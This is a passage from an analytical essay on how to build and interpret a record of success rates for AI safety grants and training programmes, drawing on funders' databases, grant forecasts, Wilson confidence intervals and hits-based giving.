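| OpenAI Foundation | A total of more than $130 million in planned grants for "AI resilience" | Any list of those grants |
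| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | A total of more than 150 grants since 2023, and details of those made through Manifund | Details of most of the rest |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 115 recommended grants in its main 2026 round | A recommendation that it withdrew after announcing it |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 13 grants in 2026 | At least five more that appear in its total for the year |

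The three grants missing from Coefficient Giving's database are worth at least $240 million, about as much as everything its main AI fund lists for 2026. They may appear later. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving usually takes a few months to add a grant and sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it first. It also leaves out a few grants because publishing them could endanger recipients or make their work less effective.

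Databases change after publication, too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund removed the withdrawn recommendation from its page, and Coefficient Giving continues to add old grants. A record should therefore include a dated copy of every list, so that a project can't drop out of the denominator when a funder updates its website.

Some AI safety grants are listed where a specialist might not look. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants totalling $450,000 for meetings between leading scientists from around the world. One is filed under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Governments and companies also run their own programmes. The British government leads AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists researchers supported by a fund that AI developers and philanthropists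 set up together.

Combining these lists creates duplicates, because successful organisations tend to attract several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had raised more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Each funder may list its own share as a separate grant.

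Counting projects more than once can distort a success rate as much as leaving out failures. If 20 of 100 projects succeed, and each success has three funders while each failure has one, there are 60 grants to successes and 80 to failures. Counting grants would then give a success rate of 43%, although only 20% of projects succeeded. The record should therefore have one entry per project, listing all its funders. Grants for general support are harder to handle because one payment may cover a dozen projects. For these, it is probably best to grade the organisation's work over the period as a whole.

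Scripts can do much of the collecting, but people need to check the results. When a volunteer launched the *EA Grants Database*, which gathers published data automatically, one reader noticed that the smallest grants looked like processing errors, and another found that Coefficient Giving's recent grants were missing. The volunteer fixed both problems. Readers can catch errors like these, which is a good argument for making the list of projects public even if the grades are private.

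Two lists compiled separately can also be used to estimate how many projects are missing from both. If one has 400 projects, the other has 300, and 200 appear on both, then the first list includes two-thirds of the projects on the second. If it also includes two-thirds of all projects, there are about 600 in total. The two lists together contain 500, so about 100 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because well-known projects are likely to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

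Grant databases don't include the safety work that AI companies do with their own staff, which is a large part of the field. A company can end an internal project without anyone outside learning that it existed. Unpaid work is nearly as hard to trace, though lists of rejected grant applicants would include people who went ahead without funding. Until companies open their records, it would be more accurate to call the result a success rate for grant-funded AI safety projects than for AI safety as a whole.

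### Fixing expectations at the time of the award

The antidepressant trials show why someone should define success before looking at the results. The definition also has to be demanding. *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* (Riley, Bibb and colleagues, 2020) examined 27,016 NIH grants and found that only 2.4% had produced no publication within five years. If success means at least one publication in that time, almost 98% of the grants succeeded, so the standard can't help anyone choose between them.

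An AI safety record could use three levels instead. The first would be whether the project delivered what it promised, such as a paper, a course or a tool. The second would be whether people outside the team used what it produced. The third would be whether it changed something that matters for safety, such as how a company tests its models. A project could pass the first level and fail the other two, and readers could choose the level they cared about.

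Expectations differ between projects, so graders also need to know what the funder hoped for. Coefficient Giving published a short summary of most grants only until mid-2025. The announcement *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains that fund managers' written reasons for their grants had been excellent but time-consuming. A grader looking at a recent grant may therefore find only a name, an amount and a line or two about its purpose.

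Numerical forecasts take less time than written reasons. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started recording them in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions with a probability and a date, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a certain milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed 2,850 of these predictions from all the causes the organization funds.

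The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217, which breaks down as follows:

0.217 = 0.250 + 0.004 − 0.037

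The 0.250 reflects how uncertain the events were, since about half of them happened. The 0.004 is a tiny penalty for stating probabilities that were too high or too low on average. The 0.037 is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, out of a possible 0.25. Staff were good at judging how often things go to plan, but much less good at judging which plans would work. They made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more effort might have helped.

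They seemed overconfident when they were almost certain. Events they considered at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though they made just eight such predictions.

The study also had weaknesses. By March 2022, 1,345 predictions had come due, but staff had marked only 743 (55%) as true or false. They were leaving many of the others until a grant came up for renewal, so the scored predictions may not be typical. The person who made a prediction usually scored it as well, and could have judged unclear cases in their own favor. An outside record should use the original forecast but have somebody else score it.

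GiveWell, which recommends grants mostly in global health, goes further and publishes its forecasts on its grant pages. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts, of 660 made between 2021 and 2023, that GiveWell could already score. GiveWell found that it and the groups it funds are often too optimistic about timing. Some forecasts also could not be scored when they came due. This risk is greater for forecasts about the funder's own future opinions than for forecasts about what a grantee will do. In 2022, for example, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but it had not updated the estimate by then.

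Private forecasts probably exist for many of the largest AI safety grants of the past decade. If Coefficient Giving shared them in confidence with graders, the graders would have a record of expectations unaffected by hindsight.

### Grading a sample

Grading thousands of projects in depth would take too long, but a random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate a success rate to within about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin would require about 400 projects. The sample must be random, or it will favour well-known projects.

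A simple random sample would include too many tiny grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. Sampling small and large projects separately and weighting the results by group size would be better. Suppose there are 1,500 small projects and 300 large ones, graders examine 50 of each, and 40% of the small ones and 60% of the large ones succeed. The overall success rate is 43%, because small projects are much more common. Averaging the two rates without weighting them would give 50%.

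Two people should grade each project without seeing each other's verdict, just as Turner and colleagues had two people extract the data independently. If both graders call 60% of projects successes, they will agree on 52% by chance alone, so 80% agreement overstates their consistency. It is 28 percentage points above chance out of a possible 48, or 58%. If that share is low, the criteria are too vague, and the graders should rewrite them using a separate set of projects before starting again.

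Graders should then write to every sampled project they can't assess from public information, and try again through the funder if nobody answers. If any outcomes remain unknown, they should report worst-case and best-case bounds. Every unknown outcome widens those bounds, so it makes sense to spend a fixed budget on finding out what happened to 100 projects rather than searching briefly for 400.

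One round of grading isn't enough, because early results can mislead, as they did for Christiano's and Ouyang's grants from the Future of Life Institute. Graders could regrade the same sample after two, five and ten years. They should keep the earlier grades to show how often those turn out to be wrong.

The published version would give totals by type of work, size of grant and year, without names. It should leave out any group with fewer than about ten projects, because readers could easily work out who was in it. To show what the standard was, it could include disguised examples of projects that only just met or missed the standard.

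### Objections to keeping score

Compiling the list and grading a sample of 100 projects would take about 3,000 hours, or $300,000 at $100 an hour. That allows 600 hours for the list and 12 hours per project for each of two graders. These are guesses, but the cost is less than a tenth of 1% of the $324.3 million that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists for 2025. A small funder couldn't afford it alone, so it makes more sense as a shared project. Finding the graders may be harder than finding the money, because most people who can judge this research are busy doing it, and many of them know the grantees.

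A more serious problem is the possible harm to grantees, which led Sempère to keep most of his verdicts private. Publishing only totals would address most of this concern, and grantees could also see their own grades and correct mistakes before the totals came out. But a leak would be painful in such a small field, and a funder who saw individual grades might use them against someone's next application. Graders could protect grantees by refusing to share individual grades with funders, but then funders couldn't learn which of their decisions had been mistakes, and there seems to be no way to have both.

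Public scores might also make funders more cautious. If a fund with a 20% success rate looks worse than one with 80%, fund managers will be tempted to back safe projects. Forecasts made at the time of the award help, because a funder who gave ten projects a 20% chance each and saw two succeed was right about the odds. A funder who gives every project a low probability to avoid embarrassment will get little credit in the Brier score for telling good projects from bad ones.

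But accurate odds don't show that the bets were worth making, because that depends on how valuable the successes were. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argued that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its example was a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million.

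This is good evidence that Manifund's grant-makers found a promising group early. But the $160 million is what another funder chose to spend, and it doesn't yet show how much safer the work has made AI. A fair record would describe the largest successes in detail alongside the success rate and the total cost, so that readers could judge whether a few successes had justified the whole cost. Even then, a journalist or board member could quote the failure rate without mentioning the successes.

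Grantees could respond by promising less, such as one paper when they expect to write three, or by arguing after a project fails that its real aim was something else. Fixing the criteria in advance prevents the second but also penalizes people who change plans for good reasons, which happens often in research. Graders could publish two success rates, one for projects that achieved their original aim and another that also counts those that achieved something equally valuable. A large gap between them would be a warning that graders were accepting too many excuses.

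The first trick is harder to stop. When a grant began, reviewers could rate how ambitious its promises were, but applicants would soon learn what earned a good rating. Funders could also start to prefer work that is easy to grade, such as courses and software, over confidential advice to a company or a government. Auditors could grade some of that advice, but only if the company or government gave them access to private records.

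## What success rates the cases support

Until someone builds such a record, a funder who wants a success rate has to take it from the cases people have already counted. Here are those cases, along with the antidepressant trials as an example of a complete record.

| Case | Unit | Who chose the cases | Number | Outcome unknown | What counts as success | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
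| Hobbhahn's examples | Project | Hobbhahn, because they were doing well | Unknown | Unknown | Doing well in April 2022 | None | 3 of 3 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Grant | Reviewers, before the work | 37 | At least 22% | Promising enough for another funder | 1.5 years | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2018–19 | Grant | Fund managers, before the work | 28 | 39% | Did at least what the fund hoped | 2 years or more | 11 of 17 (65%) |
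| ACX Grants, 2022 | Project | Alexander, then grantees who sent updates | 40 | 18% | Grantee's own rating of 5 or more out of 10 | About 1 year | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| ACX Grants for AI work, 2025 | Grant | Alexander, before the work | 7 | 14% | Delivered roughly what Alexander paid for | 1 to 3 years | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| AI Safety Camp | Person | The camp's admissions process | 101 | Counted as failures | Plausibly entered AI safety research because of the camp | Over 1 year | 8 of 101 (8%) |
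| MATS, 2024 | Person | MATS, then alumni who replied | About 157 | 54% | Does alignment research | Up to about 2 years | 56 of 72 (78%) |
| Small research agendas, 2023 | Agenda | Survey compilers, while the work was active | 11 | 36% | Still active in some form | 2 years | 6 to 10 of 11 (55–91%) |
| Antidepressant trials | Trial | Drug companies, before the results | 74 | 0% | FDA judged the trial positive | Whole trial | 38 of 74 (51%) |

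The table leaves out the Future of Humanity Institute, Ought and the other organisations that closed or changed form. They weren't drawn from a complete list of such organisations, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### Why an average would mislead

The success rates for the Future of Life Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund, ACX Grants in 2022, AI Safety Camp and MATS average 54%. Three of those cases also allow a stricter standard, which counts only Dewey's four favourite projects, the grants Sempère graded "more successful than expected", and the ACX projects with self-ratings above 5. Using this standard lowers the average to 41%.

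Unknown outcomes cause a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's 35% success rate counts grants without a verdict as failures, while the Long-Term Future Fund's 65% leaves them out. Counting them as failures would lower the Long-Term Future Fund's rate to 39% and remove most of the gap between the two funders.

The units being counted also differ. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls an agenda "an odd unit", because it can be larger than one team and the same researcher may work on several. Even grants vary in size. The Future of Life Institute's averaged about $190,000, while the 23 that Sempère assessed averaged about $35,000. The larger grants were still modest for research. Open Philanthropy was somewhat surprised to find many three-year projects running on about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

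A pooled rate would also count some successes twice, such as Apollo Research, which appears in the records of both MATS and AI Safety Camp.

A fair comparison needs the same definition of success, the same kind of grader and about the same length of follow-up. No two funders in the table meet all three conditions. The closest pair is the Long-Term Future Fund and ACX Grants in 2022, since both made small grants and both results measure projects against expectations. Their success rates were 65% and 85%, but this is weak evidence that Alexander chose better projects, because the ACX grantees graded themselves, and after only a year. With only 17 and 33 known outcomes, the gap of 20 percentage points could also plausibly be chance.

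The least fair comparison is between MATS at 78% and AI Safety Camp at 8%, because most of the apparent tenfold difference comes from measuring different things. MATS counted everyone who does alignment research, while the camp's assessors tried to count only people who changed course. The camp's own survey, which used a question closer to MATS's, found 71%.

### Uncertainty from small numbers

The success rate for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round was 13 of 37, or 35%, with no sampling error. But a funder who uses that figure to predict how a similar round will go faces uncertainty, because such rounds may usually do better and this one may have been unlucky.

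The Wilson method gives a range by testing possible true rates one at a time. If the true rate were 50%, the results of 37-grant rounds would vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 37), or 8.2 percentage points. About 95% of rounds would fall within 1.96 standard deviations, or 16 points, of 50%. The actual result of 35% is 15 points away, so the range includes 50%.

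Now try 55%. The permitted distance is still about 16 points, but the actual result is 20 points away, so 55% is out. At the other end, 22% passes the test and 20% fails it. The rates that pass run from about 22% to 51%, and this range is the 95% interval. In symbols, its two ends are the values of *P* that solve

(*p* − *P*)² = 1.96² × *P*(1 − *P*) / *n*

where *p* is the observed rate, *P* the true rate and *n* the number of cases.

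Many textbooks teach a shortcut called the Wald interval, which calculates the standard deviation once, from the observed rate, and extends the range 1.96 standard deviations to either side. It is named after the same Abraham Wald who studied the bombers, and it works badly for small samples. Of the eight marginal projects that Open Philanthropy's money probably made possible, six went fairly well. The shortcut gives a range of 45% to 105% for the success rate, while Wilson's method gives 41% to 93%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the shortcut is unreliable even where textbooks call it safe. For small samples they recommend Wilson's method or one other.

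| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Dewey's four favourites | 4 of 37 (11%) | 4–25% |
| Future of Life Institute, all promising projects | 13 of 37 (35%) | 22–51% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, known outcomes | 11 of 17 (65%) | 41–83% |
| ACX Grants, 2022 | 28 of 33 (85%) | 69–93% |
| AI Safety Camp | 8 of 101 (8%) | 4–15% |
| MATS, 2024 | 56 of 72 (78%) | 67–86% |

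Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the method assumes that projects' results are independent. Grants in the same round share reviewers and funding conditions, and FTX's collapse hurt many projects at once. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* adapts the equation to such samples by replacing *n* with another number. If the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the range for its 35% widens to between 18% and 57%.

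A larger sample doesn't solve the separate problem of missing outcomes. MATS's interval of 67% to 86% would be right if the 72 people who replied were a random sample of alumni, but they chose to reply. If MATS had ten times as many alumni and the same response rate, the interval would shrink to between 75% and 81%, but the worst-case and best-case bounds would still be 36% and 90%.

The reverse is true of the Long-Term Future Fund. Even if the six grantees with unknown outcomes all replied, a forecast for the next 23 grants would still have an interval at least 34 percentage points wide. A very cautious reader could allow for both the missing replies and the forecast's uncertainty by taking the bottom of the worst-case interval and the top of the best-case interval. That gives a range of 29% to 87%, which rules out very little.

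### Which way each rate is probably wrong

The rate for ACX Grants in 2022 is probably too high, since Alexander built the list from updates sent by grantees, who graded themselves. The projects whose ratings he didn't publish may also have been doing less well. The 33 published ratings average 6.7, while Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* gives an average of 6.5 that includes some private projects. If those were the seven without a published rating, they averaged about 5.7, which is still a little better than expected.

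MATS's 78% is probably too high for a similar reason. If alumni who do alignment research were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, the true share would be 64%. In a later call for applicants, MATS reported that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded "active" start-ups in the field. That is a respectable number of surviving start-ups, but the figure leaves out anyone whose start-up had closed, so it isn't a success rate for founding one.

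The Long-Term Future Fund's 65% is probably somewhat too high for the two rounds that Sempère studied, because it omits the grantees he could find little about. But it may be too low for the fund's whole history. Sempère noted that the fund's first two rounds went mostly to established organisations and that later grants were generally more speculative. Established organisations seem more likely to deliver what they promise, even if they would have delivered it without the grant.

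The 35% success rate for the Future of Life Institute's grants could be too high or too low. Dewey helped run the competition, which may have made him generous. But he was judging early, and his count of 13 leaves out the two training grants, which would raise the rate to 41%. So 35% seems more likely to understate than overstate the share of the 37 grants that eventually proved useful. It is surely too high for AI safety ideas in general, since only about one applicant in eight won a grant.

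AI Safety Camp's 8% figure leaves out people who went into policy work and never published a paper. It also counts all eight researchers as the camp's successes, though some of them might have entered the field without it. It is hard to say which error is larger.

The survival rate for small agendas is just as hard to correct. It is probably too low for agendas in general, since large ones should last longer. But it also leaves out exploratory research that nobody had written up, and including that research could lower the rate, since much of it may have ended within months.

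The table as a whole is also subject to selection, because it includes only funders and programmes that published enough for someone to count their results. Sempère was surprised that neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor one of its large donors had already done what he did. A funder who suspects that most of its projects have failed has less reason to publish a list or commission a survey. The portfolios that nobody has graded may therefore well be worse than those in the table, and better arithmetic on the table's figures can't correct for that.

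### When a few projects carry most of the value

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, published an essay arguing for hits-based giving. He started from expected value, by which a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy is of the second kind, and he said Open Philanthropy would consider work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

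Karnofsky had several reasons. Foundations don't need to make a profit or persuade a wide public, so they can support ideas that companies and governments won't. Venture capitalists already invest this way. The approach has also worked in philanthropy before. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that led to the Green Revolution, a large rise in crop yields in poorer countries, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.

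The historical examples are the weakest part of the argument because they are all successes, and hardly anyone remembers the foundations that made similar bets and got nothing. Karnofsky claimed only that there were at least a few such successes. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find the actual number for Open Philanthropy and offered $1,500 to have it carried out.

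If Karnofsky is right, a funder's success rate is very weak evidence of how well it is doing. Suppose two funders each back 100 projects, all of equal cost. For the first funder, one project produces 900 units of benefit, nine produce 10 units each, and ninety produce nothing, so the average project produces 9.9 units. The second funder makes safer choices, and 60 of its projects produce 10 units each while the rest produce nothing. Its success rate is 60% instead of 10%, but its average project produces only 6 units.

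Missing failures inflate the average as much as the success rate. If the record of the riskier set includes all ten successes but only ten of the ninety failures, the average (990/20, or 49.5) and the success rate (50%) both appear five times higher than they are.

A short record can mislead even if it is complete. Suppose a funder makes 23 grants, as many as Sempère assessed, and each has a 1% chance of being the huge success. There is a 79% chance (0.99²³) that none of them will be. In that case, the average grant will typically appear to be worth about 0.9, less than a tenth of its true expected value of 9.9. If one grant is the huge success, the average will be about 40, roughly four times the expected value. A board that compared this funder with the safer one after 23 grants each would wrongly prefer the safer one about four times in five.

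Large harms affect the average as much as large benefits do. If one of the ninety projects that seemed to produce nothing had done 900 units of damage, the average would fall from 9.9 to 0.9. Karnofsky advised funders to consider a grant's worst plausible outcome as well as its best, and this is a good reason to look for harm when following up on failures.

Real portfolios show some of this concentration. About 15 of the 73 ACX grants went to would-be startups. According to a footnote in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, three of these startups account for essentially all of the $50 million in value that Alexander estimated. The most valuable, the prediction market site Manifold, was worth $22 million at its last known valuation, or 44% of the total, and has since struggled to find revenue. Alexander's estimate for the whole programme therefore depends heavily on one company whose value may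 have fallen. The value is still much less concentrated than in the invented example. Startup valuations are also only a loose guide to how charitable benefits are spread, because they measure what investors hope to earn.

### What a funder can infer

The evidence is most useful for predicting whether an ordinary new project will do roughly what it promises. If an experienced grant-maker has chosen the project and its aims are modest, such as running a workshop or writing a report, a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of success is between a half and three-quarters. That is close to the range for the Long-Term Future Fund's 23 grants once the unknown outcomes are included, and Alexander's seven AI grants did at least as well. A funder should then adjust the estimate for what it knows about the project, for example raising it if the applicants have done similar work before.

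That range can easily be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose a project costs $60,000 and would be worth $100,000 if it delivers. Its expected value is $50,000 at a 50% chance of success, so the funder should decline, but $75,000 at a 75% chance, so the funder should accept. Here, a day spent looking into the applicant would probably help more than further work on the base rate.

The odds are lower for more demanding kinds of success. The Future of Life Institute's round suggests that a well-informed funder would single out between one in ten and one in three projects as promising. AI Safety Camp's record suggests that 5% to 10% of participants became researchers in the field and wouldn't have otherwise. None of the cases gives a rate for projects that changed how safely anyone builds AI.

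Success rates are almost no help in estimating the average value of a whole portfolio, which depends on the size of the largest successes and harms, how much credit the funder deserves for them, and the total cost. Suppose someone thinks that training AI with human feedback has been worth $1 billion to safety, and that Christiano's grant from the Future of Life Institute deserves 1% of the credit. The grant's share would be $10 million, more than the roughly $7 million the entire round cost, so the round would have paid for itself even if the other 36 projects achieved nothing. Someone who thinks the method mainly helped companies build powerful AI sooner would count the grant as a loss. The two could agree about the outcome of every other grant and still disagree about whether the round was a good use of money.

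The frequency of rare large successes is the hardest thing to estimate. If Christiano's and Ouyang's grants both count as large successes, the round had two among 37, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 18%. If neither grant affected what its recipient did later, the round may have had none, and the interval runs from zero to 9%. A funder can't plan much around a range of zero to 18%, especially when people picked out those two grants because they already knew what the grantees went on to do.

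Larger portfolios would make success rates easier to estimate. If 1% of grants are large successes, someone would need to follow about 300 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820, so at that rate it should have had about eight. Its records are probably among the few in AI safety that are long enough to test whether hits-based giving produces large successes, provided that someone grades the failures too.

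Until then, funders should be wary of trying to raise their success rates by copying what usually works. Alexander's grantees with impressive credentials mostly did better than the would-be founders from his blog's community, but Manifold, which he gave $20,000, came from the second group. If he had funded only people with strong credentials, more of his grants would probably have succeeded, but he would have missed the most valuable startup in the portfolio.
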